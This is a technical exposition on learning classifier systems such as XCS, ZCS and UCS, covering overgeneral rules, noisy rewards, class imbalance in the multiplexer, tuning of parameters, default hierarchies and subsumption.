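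Mutation pushes the other way, because once most positions are #, it turns more # symbols into digits than digits into # symbols. If every symbol has a 4% chance of mutating and accuracy has no effect, the formulas predict that specificity settles at about 8%. In the 6-bit multiplexer, that is about half a digit per rule, far too few to solve the task. XCS therefore has a steady tendency to overgeneralize, which differences in accuracy have to counteract.

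In the multiplexer, the overgeneral rule 1###0#:0 matches 16 inputs, twice as many as 10##0#:0, but it is wrong for four of them. Its error is 375 and its accuracy is about 0.000000001, so it loses to an accurate rule wherever the two compete. Even ##000#:0, which is wrong for one of its eight inputs, has an error of about 219 and an accuracy of 0.00000002. Kovacs proposed in 1997 that XCS can combine the pressures toward accuracy and generality to find a complete, accurate and maximally general set of rules. But if an overgeneral rule fails so rarely that its error stays below the tolerance, set pressure favors it.

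### Sharing the reward instead

XCS is not the only way to preserve rules for different situations. Horn, Goldberg and Deb (1994), in *Implicit niching in a learning classifier system*, argue that the natural way is to make competing rules share rewards. Some ordinary genetic algorithms use a similar method called fitness sharing, which divides each candidate's fitness by the number of similar candidates to favor scarce solutions over crowded ones. The designer has to decide what counts as similar in fitness sharing, but not in a classifier system, where rules that match the same input and recommend the same action split one reward. Horn and colleagues show that each part of this process corresponds to a part of explicit fitness sharing, so researchers can apply earlier results about one to the other.

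In the two-state example, sharing made the larger reward support more rules instead of stronger ones. Wilson objected that this makes a classifier system hard to analyze, because a rule's strength no longer shows how much reward to expect. Bull and Hurst answer that each rule could keep a separate record of the total reward in its niche. Wilson also argued that a strength-based genetic algorithm cannot identify overgeneral rules. But Bull and Hurst's two-state model showed that sharing can remove such rules without identifying them, if strengths change at a suitable rate.

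Bull and Hurst's maze experiments support both sides of this dispute. In Woods1, a small grid where the shortest paths to food average 1.7 steps, ZCS needed about 3 steps with Wilson's settings. It needed about 1.9 after Bull and Hurst raised the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowered the discount factor from 0.71 to 0.02. They got near-optimal results in Woods101, a maze where two cells look the same but require different moves, by giving ZCS a one-bit memory and setting both the learning rate and the discount factor to 0.4. They also changed the rates of mutation and breeding.

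Part of the earlier gap between ZCS and XCS came from how researchers measured them. XCS was usually tested with the genetic algorithm off and the best action always chosen, whereas ZCS was tested with the genetic algorithm running and actions chosen by roulette wheel. When Bull and Hurst tested ZCS in Woods1 under the easier XCS conditions, it became optimal with their settings and needed 2.3 steps on average to reach food with Wilson's settings.

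Reward sharing alone can therefore make strength-based fitness work, but Bull and Hurst needed different settings for different tasks. A user who doesn't know the best policy in advance can't easily tell whether the settings are right. Adding niche breeding to ZCS may not fix this, since Bull found that a niche genetic algorithm can disrupt reward sharing in a similar system.

XCS divides one unit of fitness among the rules in an action set, which is a kind of sharing, and this division seems to matter. UCS, a descendant of XCS for tasks where the program is given the right answer after each attempt, originally gave each rule a fitness that did not depend on its neighbors. Bull reports that UCS performed better when researchers added accuracy relative to those neighbors, particularly on data where some classes were much rarer than others.

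### What accuracy costs

XCS needs more rules than a strength-based system because it also keeps rules for wrong actions. In the two-state example, 0:0 and 1:1 are enough to act correctly, but XCS also needs 0:1 and 1:0. In the 6-bit multiplexer, eight maximally general rules give all the right answers. XCS keeps another eight with the same conditions and the opposite answers, and these accurately predict a reward of 0. UCS keeps only the rules for right answers, and it learned faster than XCS on several standard tests.

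XCS also rejects some useful generalizations, such as a "go" rule that is right in two states but earns 3000 in one and 1000 in the other. If the states are equally common, the rule predicts 2000, misses by 1000 every time, and has almost no accuracy, so XCS has to learn two rules where one would do.

Discounting makes such cases common in tasks with several steps. Suppose north is the right move in two neighboring cells, worth 1000 in the cell next to the goal and 710 in the other. If the program visits both equally often, a single rule covering both cells predicts 855 and has an error of 145, so its accuracy is about 0.0000002. Bull and Hurst modeled ZCS on a two-step task in which the rule #:1 was correct on both steps, and ZCS settled mainly on that rule. They point out that XCS cannot generalize across time steps in this way.

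A complete set of predictions sometimes helps when rewards change. Bull and Hurst consider a task in which action 0 earns 3000 in state 0 and 8 in state 1, while action 1 earns 1000 in both. XCS should learn the rules 0:0, 1:0 and #:1. If the two rewards for action 0 are swapped, XCS can keep all three rules and update two predictions. ZCS has few copies of 1:0 then, and in the model it took about 5000 rounds of breeding to adapt.

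If the rewards for the correct actions are swapped instead, so that action 1 in state 1 earns 3000 and action 0 in state 0 earns 1000, XCS has to replace #:1 with two narrower rules. ZCS already has the rules it needs, and in the model it adjusted their numbers in about 500 rounds. Bull and Hurst ran only the ZCS model and inferred how XCS would respond, so they did not compare the two systems directly.

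### When noise makes an overgeneral rule fit

A rule's prediction can be wrong because the rule covers states with different rewards or because the reward varies at random within a single state. XCS records both as prediction error and can't distinguish them. Kovacs and colleagues distinguished strong from fit overgeneral rules in 2001, and in 2004 Kovacs showed how to construct fit overgeneral rules for XCS by making the reward noisier in some states than in others. The same method does not produce them in SB-XCS, which has a different weakness.

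A new two-state example shows how this can happen. In state 0, action 0 always gives a reward of 1000 and action 1 always gives 0. In state 1, action 0 always gives 600, while action 1 gives either 0 or 2000 with equal probability. Action 1's average reward is 1000, so it is the better choice. The two states are equally common, and the program tries both actions equally often while it learns.

| Rule | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Prediction | Error |
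| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0:0 | 1000 | no match | 1000 | 0 |
| 0:1 | 0 | no match | 0 | 0 |
| 1:0 | no match | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 1:1 | no match | 0 or 2000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| #:0 | 1000 | 600 | 800 | 200 |
| #:1 | 0 | 0 or 2000 | 500 | 750 |

The correct rule 1:1 has the best possible prediction, but it misses by 1000 every time. The overgeneral rule #:1 has a smaller error because half of its experience comes from state 0, where the reward never varies. Both errors are far above the tolerance, so only their ratio affects the rules' relative accuracy. With ν = 5, the accuracy of #:1 is (1000/750)^5 ≈ 4.2 times that of 1:1.

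When the program takes action 1 in state 1, #:1 therefore receives about 81% of the fitness and 1:1 about 19%. In state 0, #:1 receives almost nothing, because 0:1 predicts perfectly there. The average fitness of #:1 is about 0.40, compared with 0.19 for the correct rule, 1:1, so #:1 is more than twice as likely to be a parent in state 1. Its advantage persists as its copies multiply.

XCS may act correctly at first. With one copy of each rule, the weighted prediction for action 1 in state 1 is about 660, slightly above the 600 for action 0. As #:1 spreads, the prediction for action 1 falls. It drops below 600 once #:1 has about twice as many copies as 1:1, and XCS then switches to the worse action. If 1:1 disappears, the prediction is 500, half the true average.

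A program that followed the strongest rule would do well here, because on average the strongest rules are 0:0 in state 0 and 1:1 in state 1, each with a strength of 1000. The closest overgeneral rule, #:0, has a strength of 800. This example is artificial and needs a large difference in noise between the states, but Bull cites experiments in which ZCS, a strength-based system, outperformed XCS in some classes of noisy task.

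Noise makes generalization harder for XCS even when it is the same in every state. Tatsumi, Komine and colleagues (2016), in *Variance-based Learning Classifier System without Convergence of Reward Estimation*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 300 to all rewards in the 6-bit multiplexer. Even a perfect rule's reward predictions were then off by about 240 on average, far above the usual tolerance of 10. XCS and two modified versions all reached 100% correct answers, but XCS's population shrank only to about 110 distinct rules, compared with about 30 for each modified version.

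Both versions give each rule its own error tolerance, based on how much rewards vary within each state it covers. The newer version also compares the largest difference in average reward between any two states a rule covers with the smallest difference between any two actions in a single state. If the first is smaller, it can treat the rule as accurate. In the noisy two-state example, the averages for #:1 differ by 1000 between states, while the smallest difference between actions is 400, so the rule would fail this test. *Learning Classifier System Based on Mean of Reward* (Tatsumi, Sato and Takadama, 2017) also uses mean rewards to separate accurate from inaccurate rules under noise.

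The 2016 program makes these comparisons using a table with an entry for every action in every state. The 6-bit multiplexer needs only 128 entries, but each additional input digit doubles that number. For larger tasks, the table removes much of the benefit of the # symbol, which lets a classifier system learn without one.

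## The imbalanced multiplexer: what happens when exceptions become rare

XCS rejects an overgeneral rule only if the rule's prediction error is above the error tolerance. The error is usually that high in the standard multiplexer, where both answers are right equally often. In *Mining Imbalanced Data with Learning Classifier Systems*, Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla made one answer progressively rarer to find out when XCS would fail to learn it.

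### The experiment

They used the 11-bit multiplexer, in which three address digits select one of eight data digits. Sixteen maximally general correct rules cover all 2048 inputs, with two rules for each address. Orriols Puig lists all sixteen in *Some Results on the use of UCS in Imbalanced Domains*. The pair for address 000 is 0000#######:0 and 0001#######:1.

The experimenters created the imbalance by discarding most of the inputs whose right answer was 1. The imbalance ratio, ir, is the number of common inputs (right answer 0) that XCS receives for each rare input (right answer 1). The experimenters tested ratios from 1 to 512. XCS had 800 rules, a learning rate β of 0.2 and an error tolerance ε0 of 1, which is stricter than the tolerance of 10 in the earlier examples. The rewards were the usual 1000 and 0.

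At every ratio, XCS quickly learned to answer all the common inputs correctly. Its accuracy on rare inputs, averaged over ten runs, depended on the ratio. Up to a ratio of 16, XCS learned to answer all of them correctly. At 32, accuracy on them reached about 95% after a million steps and 100% after two million. At 64, it stayed below 20%, and further training did not help. Above 64, XCS answered 0 to every input.

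This was not simply a shortage of examples. At a ratio of 128, a million steps still include about 7750 rare inputs. Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla looked at the final rules from one run at this ratio and found that two rules made up 751 of the 800:

| Rule | Prediction | Error | Fitness | Copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ###########:0 | 1000 | 0.00012 | 0.98 | 385 |
| ###########:1 | 0.00012 | 0.000074 | 0.98 | 366 |

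Both rules ignore every digit of the input. According to the first, answering 0 always earns 1000, and according to the second, answering 1 always earns nothing. A program with these two rules always answers 0 and is right 128 times in 129, or 99.2% of the time. Orriols Puig mocks boasts about such scores in his slides. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the failure, so the experimenters measured accuracy on common and rare inputs separately.

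Overgeneral rules made up about 15% of the population at a ratio of 64, about 90% at 128, and all of it at 256. Even the 15% at a ratio of 64 was enough to ruin performance on rare inputs, presumably because too few correct rules covered those inputs to compete with the overgeneral ones.

### How rare an exception XCS should be able to detect

Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla calculated how large the error of an overgeneral rule should be. The rule ###########:0 is right for ir inputs out of every ir + 1. If Rmax is the reward for a correct answer, its prediction should settle at

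p = Rmax · ir/(1 + ir)

The rule then misses by Rmax − p on common inputs and by p on rare ones. Weighting each miss by how often it occurs gives the expected error:

ε = 2 · Rmax · ir/(1 + ir)²

At a ratio of 1 this is 500, and at 128 it is 15.4. For large ratios it is close to 2 · Rmax/ir, so the error falls to the tolerance when

ir ≈ 2 · Rmax/ε0

With a reward of 1000 and a tolerance of 1, XCS should be able to detect that the rule is inaccurate at ratios below about 2000. In the experiment it failed at 64, about a thirtieth of that limit. With the tolerance of 10 from the earlier examples, the theoretical limit would be only about 200.

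Beyond the limit, XCS ignores the rule's failures, as it would ignore a few mislabeled examples. A lower tolerance lets it detect rarer exceptions, but noisy rewards then make more correct rules look inaccurate.

The formula extends easily to other rewards. Suppose that a rule earns c where it is right and i where it is wrong, with c larger than i, and that it is wrong in a fraction q of cases. Its prediction is (1 − q)c + qi. It misses by q(c − i) when it is right and by (1 − q)(c − i) when it is wrong, so its expected error is

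2q(1 − q)(c − i)

The error grows in proportion to the gap between the two rewards, so a mistake with a larger penalty is easier to detect. In the go-or-stop machine with rewards of 100 and −1000 for going, the gap is 1100. With a tolerance of 1, the error of "always go" exceeds the tolerance unless fewer than about one signal in 2200 is blocked. If a collision instead gives a reward of −10,000, the limit is about one in 20,200.

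With strength-based scoring, the corresponding limits were only one in 11 and one in 101. Strength averages the collisions and successes, while the error measures how far apart they are.

But a large penalty for collisions helps only if the rare case occurs during training. If one signal in 20,000 is blocked and training lasts 10,000 steps, the chance that no blocked signal occurs is 61%. The rule "always go" then has an error of 0, however large the penalty.

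### An error estimate that forgets

The theoretical limit assumes that each rule's recorded error is close to its long-run average. At a ratio of 128, the two dominant rules should have had errors of about 15, but their recorded errors were almost zero. Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla traced this to the learning rate, β. A β of 0.2 weights recent rewards so heavily that the effect of a rare miss soon disappears.

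They don't calculate how soon, but the answer follows from the XCS update rules. Suppose that ###########:0 has a prediction of 1000 and an error of 0 when a rare input arrives, and the program answers 0 and receives a reward of 0. XCS updates the prediction first, to 1000 + 0.2 × (0 − 1000) = 800. It then updates the error to 0 + 0.2 × (800 − 0) = 160, far above the tolerance.

Now suppose that the next n rewards are all 1000. Each one removes a fifth of the remaining gap between the prediction and 1000, so the prediction becomes

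p = 1000 − 200 × 0.8ⁿ

The error also shrinks by a fifth each time, but XCS adds a fifth of the latest miss. The result is

ε = 0.8ⁿ × (160 + 40n)

The error is 1.14 after 32 correct answers and 0.94 after 33, so XCS treats the rule as fully accurate again 33 uses after a miss. At a ratio of 128, the rule averages 128 correct uses between misses.

The long-run average of the recorded error is roughly right. XCS updates the prediction before the error, so each miss counts for 20% less and the average is 12.3 instead of 15.4. The problem is that XCS calculates accuracy from the current error, which is very high for a short time after each miss and close to zero for most of the remaining time.

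The next table shows how much of the time this happens. The third column gives the approximate chance that the rule has not missed in its last 33 uses, calculated in the same way rather than taken from the experiment.

| Imbalance ratio | Expected error | Share of the time the rule counts as accurate | Rare inputs answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 111 | 13% | 100% |
| 32 | 59 | 36% | 100%, after two million steps |
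| 64 | 30 | 60% | below 20% |
| 128 | 15 | 77% | 0% |
| 256 | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| 512 | 4 | 94% | 0% |

XCS began to fail at about the ratio where the overgeneral rule counts as accurate more than half the time. This may be partly a coincidence, since a higher ratio also causes other problems. Still, at a ratio of 64 the expected error was 30 times the tolerance, so the theoretical limit alone doesn't explain the failure.

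A larger penalty only slightly prolongs a mistake's effect on a rule's error, because the effect decays exponentially. When the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1000, the error takes 33 correct uses to fall below 1. Raising the gap to 10,000 increases this to 45 uses.

To check that β was responsible, Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla started a population with just the two all-# rules and turned off the genetic algorithm and the creation of new rules. They ran it at a ratio of 128 and recorded the error of ###########:0 every 1000 steps. With β at 0.2, the error was almost always close to 0, with occasional peaks. With β at 0.002, it stayed much closer to the theoretical value.

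They then ran the full program with β at 0.002. The rules' error estimates were now more accurate, but XCS did no better on rare inputs, and overgeneral rules persisted at high ratios. At a very low learning rate, a new, correct rule gains fitness slowly and can lose to its overgeneral parent before its fitness reflects its quality. But the larger problem was that rules for rare inputs had few chances to reproduce.

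### Starved niches

XCS breeds rules only from the current action set, so it can create new ones for a niche only when one of that niche's inputs comes up. Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla call niches for rare inputs "starved" and niches for common inputs "nourished."

In the 11-bit multiplexer, the rare inputs fall into eight groups, one for each address, and the program tries two answers at random. A given pair of rare group and answer therefore comes up on average once in 2 × 8 × (1 + ir) steps, or once in 2064 steps at a ratio of 128. A pair of common group and answer comes up about once in 16 steps, and each all-# rule is in the action set on half of all steps.

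In the experiment, the breeding threshold, θGA, made each action set wait 25 steps between rounds of breeding. Common niches and all-# rules therefore bred roughly every 25 steps, about 80 times as often as a rare niche. Deletion draws from the whole population, so each rule that breeds in a common niche may displace a rule from a rare one.

If the last correct rule for a rare niche disappears, it is hard to replace. XCS creates a rule directly from an input only when the matching rules don't cover enough different actions. Once the population contains both ###########:0 and ###########:1, every input has a matching rule for each answer, so XCS stops creating rules this way. A correct rule must then come from mutation or crossover.

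The rule 0001#######:1 has four specific digits. With a 4% chance of mutation per symbol, about 1 in 400,000 copies of ###########:1 gains all four at once. A copy is more likely to gain them one or two at a time, but a rule with only some of the four is still overgeneral. For example, 00#1#######:1 is always right for address 000 but usually wrong for address 001, because most of the inputs it matches there have the common answer, 0.

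### When the correct rules survive but lose the vote

An overgeneral rule can also cause failures without displacing the correct rules. In *Class Imbalance Problem in UCS Classifier System*, Orriols trained UCS, a descendant of XCS that receives the right answer after each attempt, to classify points on a four-by-four checkerboard by the color of their square. The training set started with 4096 points, 256 in each square. Orriols then repeatedly halved the number of points in the squares of one color, which became the rare class.

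UCS classified the board correctly at an imbalance ratio of 8. At a ratio of 16, it assigned almost the whole board to the common class. Yet its eight most numerous rules were correct rules for the eight rare-class squares, each with perfect accuracy and a fitness of 1.

The failure came from how UCS votes, which is by adding up the fitness of the matching rules for each class and choosing the class with the larger total. In this version, a rule's fitness was its accuracy raised to the tenth power. At a ratio of 16, an overgeneral rule that assigns the whole board to the common class is right 94% of the time, so its fitness is about 0.54. The most numerous correct rule had 39 copies, and 73 copies of the overgeneral rule are enough to outvote it. At a ratio of 8, the overgeneral rule's accuracy is 89% and its fitness is only 0.31, so it would need 126 copies.

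Orriols found similar overgeneral rules at every ratio above 2, including ratios at which UCS made no mistakes. The rules caused no mistakes until their fitness and numbers were high enough to win the vote. A test of UCS's answers would therefore have shown a sudden failure between ratios of 8 and 16, although its cause was already in the population at lower ratios.

Orriols tried to fix this by having UCS calculate a rule's accuracy separately for each class and average the results, so both classes counted equally however many examples they had. A rule that assigns everything to the common class then scores 100% on that class and 0% on the rare one, for an average of 50%. Raising this to the tenth power gives a fitness of about 0.001.

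At ratios of 16 and 32, the new measure greatly improved the map of the board, and the population at 16 contained no overgeneral rules. At 128, UCS found only four of the eight rare-class squares. At that ratio, each rare-class square contained just two training points, which is little evidence for a whole square. If those points were mislabeled, UCS would be right to ignore them, as Orriols acknowledges.

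The new measure also left gaps near the edges of the squares. A rule that grew slightly past an edge lost half its accuracy as soon as it covered one point of the other class. Orriols tried a version that gave a class less weight until the rule had covered 50 examples of it. This closed many of the gaps but let some overgeneral rules return at the highest ratios.

### Tuning XCS for rare cases

For XCS, Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla recommend lowering the learning rate in proportion to the imbalance ratio, so that the error estimate still reflects the last rare case when the next one arrives. They also recommend raising the breeding threshold in proportion to the ratio, so that common niches breed less often.

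They repeated the runs that had failed, at ratios of 64, 128, 256 and 512. They set β to 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 and the threshold to 200, 400, 800 and 1600. XCS now solved the problem up to a ratio of 256, eight times the previous limit, with the same 800 rules.

The lower learning rate helps because it makes the all-# rule's error fall more slowly after a miss. Under the update rules, with β at 0.02, the error takes about 235 correct uses to fall below 1, compared with 33 at the original rate. At a ratio of 128, another miss usually comes before then, so the error stays above the tolerance most of the time. An error of 15 gives the rule an accuracy of only about 0.0000001.

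The higher threshold changes how the 800 rules are divided among the niches. At a ratio of 256, a common niche breeds about 160 times as often as a rare one when the threshold is 25, but only about five times as often when it is 800. If each niche's share of the population matches its share of the breeding, as in the model by Butz and colleagues, and there are no overgeneral rules, a rare niche would average less than one rule at the lower threshold and about eight at the higher one. This estimate is rough, but it shows how 800 rules could be too few at the lower threshold but enough at the higher one.

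The higher threshold slows learning, because rules in the common niches also reproduce less often. The tuned runs lasted up to five million steps. The experiments don't show how much each change contributed, since Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla tested a lower learning rate alone and both changes together, but not a higher threshold alone.

The tuned program still failed at a ratio of 512, well below the theoretical limit of 2000. The suspected cause was that the initial population contained too few rules for rare inputs. In *Evolutionary rule-based systems for imbalanced data sets*, Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla (2008) give a bound on the population needed to supply such rules, which grows in proportion to n(1 + ir), where n is the number of classes and ir is the imbalance ratio. If 800 rules were just enough at a ratio of 16, a ratio of 256 would require about 12,000. They take this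 linear growth as evidence that XCS is robust, but a case that comes up once in a million steps would still require a very large population.

### Finding the ratio during training

All these settings depend on the imbalance ratio, which a user may not know. The relevant ratio is between neighboring niches that an overgeneral rule might combine. Counting the examples in each class isn't enough to find it, because a class with many examples can still contain a rare kind of case.

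Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla therefore used the overgeneral rules themselves to estimate the ratio between the classes. Their program counts how many examples of each class such a rule has matched. If the rule has enough experience and many copies, and the estimated ratio is below the theoretical limit, the program adjusts β and the breeding threshold. To choose β, it simulates one rare case followed by a run of common ones, and lowers β until the rule's prediction stays close to its true average.

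This version started from the original settings, β = 0.2 and a threshold of 25, and also solved the 11-bit multiplexer up to a ratio of 256. It took a little longer than the hand-tuned version because the overgeneral rules had to spread before the program could measure the imbalance. The method also needs some rare cases, because an overgeneral rule that has never matched one looks correct and provides no ratio to estimate.

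Orriols-Puig, Bernadó-Mansilla and colleagues extended the theory to five elements that XCS needs to learn rare classes in *Facetwise analysis of XCS for problems with class imbalances* (2009). They modeled each element separately, tested the models on artificial problems, and combined them to find the settings at which XCS learns rare classes efficiently. With these settings, XCS solved highly imbalanced problems on which it had previously failed. Orriols Puig's slides sketch a similar combined model for UCS as a region with two limits. If the population is too small for the imbalance ratio, rare niches can't keep their rules, and adding rules helps. Beyond a certain ratio, accurate rules never take over the rare niches, however large the population is.

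Many practical tasks have continuous inputs, for which XCS uses rules with intervals, such as "temperature between 20 and 30," instead of digits and # symbols. Orriols-Puig, Llorà and Goldberg (2010), in *How XCS deals with rarities in domains with continuous attributes*, found that this form of XCS may also fail to learn concepts with few examples. They added a mechanism that creates new, specific rules wherever there are signs of a rare case, because XCS otherwise stops creating rules from inputs once overgeneral rules match every input.

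Another option is to change the rewards. *Cost-sensitive XCS classifier system addressing imbalance problems* (2008) proposes a larger reward, based on the imbalance ratio, for correctly identifying the rare class, and reports that XCS is robust to imbalance when the rewards are set well. The error formula suggests how this might work in the multiplexer. The larger reward raises both the prediction and the error of "always answer 1," but doesn't change the error of "always answer 0," which still earns 1000 or nothing. If the reward for a correct 1 is 1000 times the ratio, the two all-# rules predict the same reward, so their predictions no longer lead XCS to choose 0 every time.

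### Results on real data

Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla tested XCS and UCS, both automatically tuned, against three standard learning programs on 25 real data sets. The data came from twelve problems, including medical diagnosis and identifying types of glass. They scored each program by multiplying the share of rare-class cases it got right by the share of common-class cases it got right, so a program that always chose the common class would score 0.

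| Program | Average score (out of 100) | Significant wins and losses, all 25 sets | Significant wins and losses, seven most imbalanced sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCS | 68.2 | 18 wins, 14 losses | 4 wins, 0 losses |
| C4.5 (decision tree) | 66.0 | 10 wins, 26 losses | 3 wins, 0 losses |
| XCS | 65.9 | 20 wins, 8 losses | 2 wins, 1 loss |
| IBk (nearest neighbors) | 65.6 | 22 wins, 11 losses | 2 wins, 1 loss |
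| SMO (support vector machine) | 53.9 | 18 wins, 29 losses | 0 wins, 9 losses |

An overall statistical test found no significant difference among the five programs. By wins and losses between each pair of programs on each data set, XCS did best overall and UCS did best on the most imbalanced sets.

These results provide little evidence about very rare cases. The highest ratio in any data set was about 23, below the level at which even the untuned XCS failed on the multiplexer. That data set had only nine rare examples, and the scores varied widely between test rounds. XCS, for example, averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 42. On another data set, with a ratio of about 12, all five programs scored 0.

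The imbalance ratio also predicts difficulty poorly. Two nearly balanced data sets were hard for every program, possibly because they contained rare kinds of cases within a class. *Effects of distance between classes and training dataset size on imbalance datasets* reports tests on 250 artificial data sets, in which XCS coped with some imbalanced problems if the training set was large enough and the distance between the classes was suitable.

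### Showing the rare cases more often

Resampling changes the training data instead of the program. It adds examples of the rare class or removes examples of the common class until the two are balanced. Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla tested four methods with all five programs. One duplicated randomly chosen rare examples. Another, SMOTE, created new rare examples by interpolating between existing ones that were close together. A variant of SMOTE did this only within clusters. The last method removed common examples that were far from the boundary between the classes.

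For each program, they ranked the original data and the four resampled versions from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on every data set. SMOTE had the best average rank for both XCS (2.5, versus 3.5 for the original data) and UCS (2.2, versus 3.4). But the overall differences were not statistically significant, and on five data sets resampling made many of the programs worse. Orriols Puig warns in his slides that resampling changes what the program is supposed to learn and can create new rare cases or noise.

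In the imbalanced multiplexer, resampling should work well. The rare inputs are exactly those with one of the two answers, so repeating them until both answers are equally common would restore something close to the standard task. Resampling is harder when the exceptions have the same label as many ordinary cases. Suppose a machine should stop for any of ten reasons, nine common and one very rare. Balancing "go" against "stop" would barely change how often the rare reason comes up compared with the other nine. To correct that imbalance, the designer has to know that the rare reason exists and recognize examples of it.

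## General rules and their exceptions: default hierarchies and subsumption

In the imbalanced multiplexer, copies of the rule ###########:0 crowded out the correct rules for rare inputs. The same rule would be useful if narrower rules could override it. Eight rules like 0001#######:1 together match every input whose correct answer is 1, and ###########:0 is correct for all the rest. These nine rules solve the 11-bit multiplexer, which takes sixteen rules without overriding.

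A default hierarchy consists of a general rule, called the default, and narrower rules that override it, called exceptions. *XCS-DH* gives the example that all dogs are friendly, except the neighbor's. John Holland and his colleagues promoted the idea in their 1986 book *Induction*. Part of the appeal is that a default gives the program something reasonable to do before it has learned the exceptions.

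XCS reduces the number of rules in a different way, called subsumption. When a general rule looks accurate, XCS deletes narrower rules that recommend the same action in some of the situations the general rule already covers. XCS treats these narrower rules as redundant because the general rule seems to be always right, whereas a default hierarchy needs its exceptions because the default is sometimes wrong.

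### How bids gave exceptions priority

In Holland's 1986 system, the rules that match an input compete in an auction. Bull and Kovacs give the formula for each rule's bid:

bid = k × specificity × strength

Here k is a constant well below 1, and specificity is again the fraction of positions without a #. The program picks the winner by roulette-wheel selection, so each rule's chance of winning is proportional to its bid. It subtracts the winner's bid from the winner's strength and passes it to the rules that won on the previous step. If the winner's action earns a reward, the program adds it to the winner's strength. Holland compared the rules to middlemen in a commercial chain.

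The go-or-stop machine needs a small change to fit this scheme, because #:go has a specificity of 0 and would always bid nothing. Suppose the machine receives two digits. The first is always 1, to show that the power is on, and the second is 0 when the way is clear and 1 when it is blocked. The default is now 1#:go, with a specificity of 0.5, and the exception is 11:stop, with a specificity of 1.

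Let k be 0.1 and both strengths be 1000. When the way is clear, only the default matches, and the machine goes. When the way is blocked, the default's bid is 50 and the exception's is 100, so the machine stops two times in three. If the program always chose the rule with the highest bid, the machine would stop every time.

### Why the priority fades

The two strengths do not stay equal. In a task with one step, each use of a rule subtracts its bid from its strength and adds the reward. The strength therefore levels off when the bid equals the rule's average reward:

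strength = average reward / (k × specificity)

A general rule gives up a smaller share of its strength each time it wins, so it accumulates more before it levels off. With a reward of 1000 for correct actions, the exception's strength settles at 10,000 and its bid at 1000. If the default won only when the exception did not apply, its strength would settle at 20,000. Its bid would also be 1000, so the exception would lose the advantage that its specificity was supposed to provide.

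With a roulette wheel, the default also wins some of the auctions in which it is wrong. If one signal in ten is blocked, its bid settles at about 949 and its strength at about 19,000. The exception then wins only 51% of the auctions when the way is blocked, so the machine hits the obstacle almost half the time. (These figures follow from the bid formula alone. Holland's full system had further mechanisms that could change them.)

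A new exception is in a worse position. If both rules start with a strength of 1000 and the first nine signals are clear, the default's bid rises from 50 to about 400 while the exception's stays at 100. The exception then has a 20% chance of winning on the first blocked signal. A program that always chose the highest bid would almost never try the exception, so the exception's strength would have little chance to grow.

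Holland's genetic algorithm adds to the problem because it picks parents by strength. Once the strengths settle, the default is almost twice as likely as the exception to become a parent. Rick Riolo and Stewart Wilson both reported in 1988 that making bids depend on specificity did not produce good generalization. The systems tended to overgeneralize early in learning and then overspecialize as the genetic algorithm continued.

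Default hierarchies also make it hard to assign credit. If the exception always wins when the way is blocked, the default earns 1000 every time and looks like a perfect rule. If the exception disappears, the default's average falls to 900. A program that scores each rule by its own rewards does not credit the exception for this difference. According to *XCS-DH*, researchers were once very interested in default hierarchies but abandoned them because these credit problems were so hard to solve. In *Reinforcement learning with classifier systems*, Smith and Goldberg (1992) tried to rescue the idea by forming default hierarchies adaptively.

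The economist Justin Smith (2008) points out in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* that the rules in a classifier system are generally indifferent to risk, so an unreliable rule bids about as much as a reliable one with the same specificity and average reward. A program could still look for defaults that need exceptions by checking how much their rewards vary.

When Wilson simplified Holland's design into ZCS, he removed the bidding, so a narrow rule no longer had any priority over a general one.

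### Scoring the whole list instead

The credit problem is easier if the program scores complete sets of rules. Shoeleh and colleagues distinguish two families of classifier systems. In the Michigan family, which includes ZCS and XCS, each member of the population is a single rule. In the Pittsburgh family, each member is a complete set of rules, and the genetic algorithm looks for the best set.

A rule set can be an ordered list in which the first matching rule decides. The survey *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)* (Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) includes EVOTER, a system that can run its rules this way. For the go-or-stop machine, the list "if blocked, stop; otherwise, go" averages 1000 per signal, while "always go" averages 900. The exception raises the whole list's score, so the program doesn't have to work out how much credit the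 exception deserves.

This works less well for very rare exceptions. If one signal in a thousand is blocked, the two lists average 1000 and 999, and they score the same in any test with no blocked signal. The designer or the program also has to choose a default, and the performance of such lists can depend heavily on that choice.

### Why XCS does not support defaults

XCS could not keep "always go" (#:go) as a default even if it had a good exception rule. During learning, XCS often picks its action at random, so it sometimes goes when the way is blocked, whatever "if blocked, stop" predicts. If the way is blocked one time in ten, these failures leave #:go with almost no accuracy. "If clear, go" (0:go) then takes nearly all the fitness the two rules share when the way is clear.

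XCS also has no way to give a rule priority for being narrower, so it needs four accurate rules for the go-or-stop machine, while a default hierarchy needs two.

### Subsumption step by step

Many rules that XCS creates are accurate but unnecessary. In the 6-bit multiplexer, the rule 10##0#:0 has three # symbols. Replacing one or more of them with digits gives 26 narrower rules, all of which are also always right. In the 11-bit multiplexer, each maximally general correct rule has 2186 narrower versions. The narrower rules disappear eventually because they enter fewer action sets, but subsumption removes them at once.

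Suppose that XCS breeds from 10##0#:0 and mutation produces 10#10#:0. Before adding the new rule to the population, XCS runs three tests on the parent:

1. Experience: has the parent been in more than θsub action sets? A common value of θsub is 20.
2. Accuracy: is the parent's recorded error below the tolerance ε0?
3. Generality: does the parent have the same action as the new rule, and does it match every input that the new rule matches, plus others?

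If the parent passes all three, XCS discards the new rule and adds one to the parent's count of copies. The population still has the same total number of rules, but fewer distinct ones.

XCS applies subsumption in two places. One of these, GA subsumption, checks new rules against their parents and, in some versions, against other rules too. *Inducing Generalized Multi-Label Rules with Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) describes a system that checks each new rule against its parents first and then, if neither absorbs it, against the whole population. Rules in that system can assign several labels to one example, so its generality test also requires the absorbing rule to specify at least as much about the labels as the rule it replaces.

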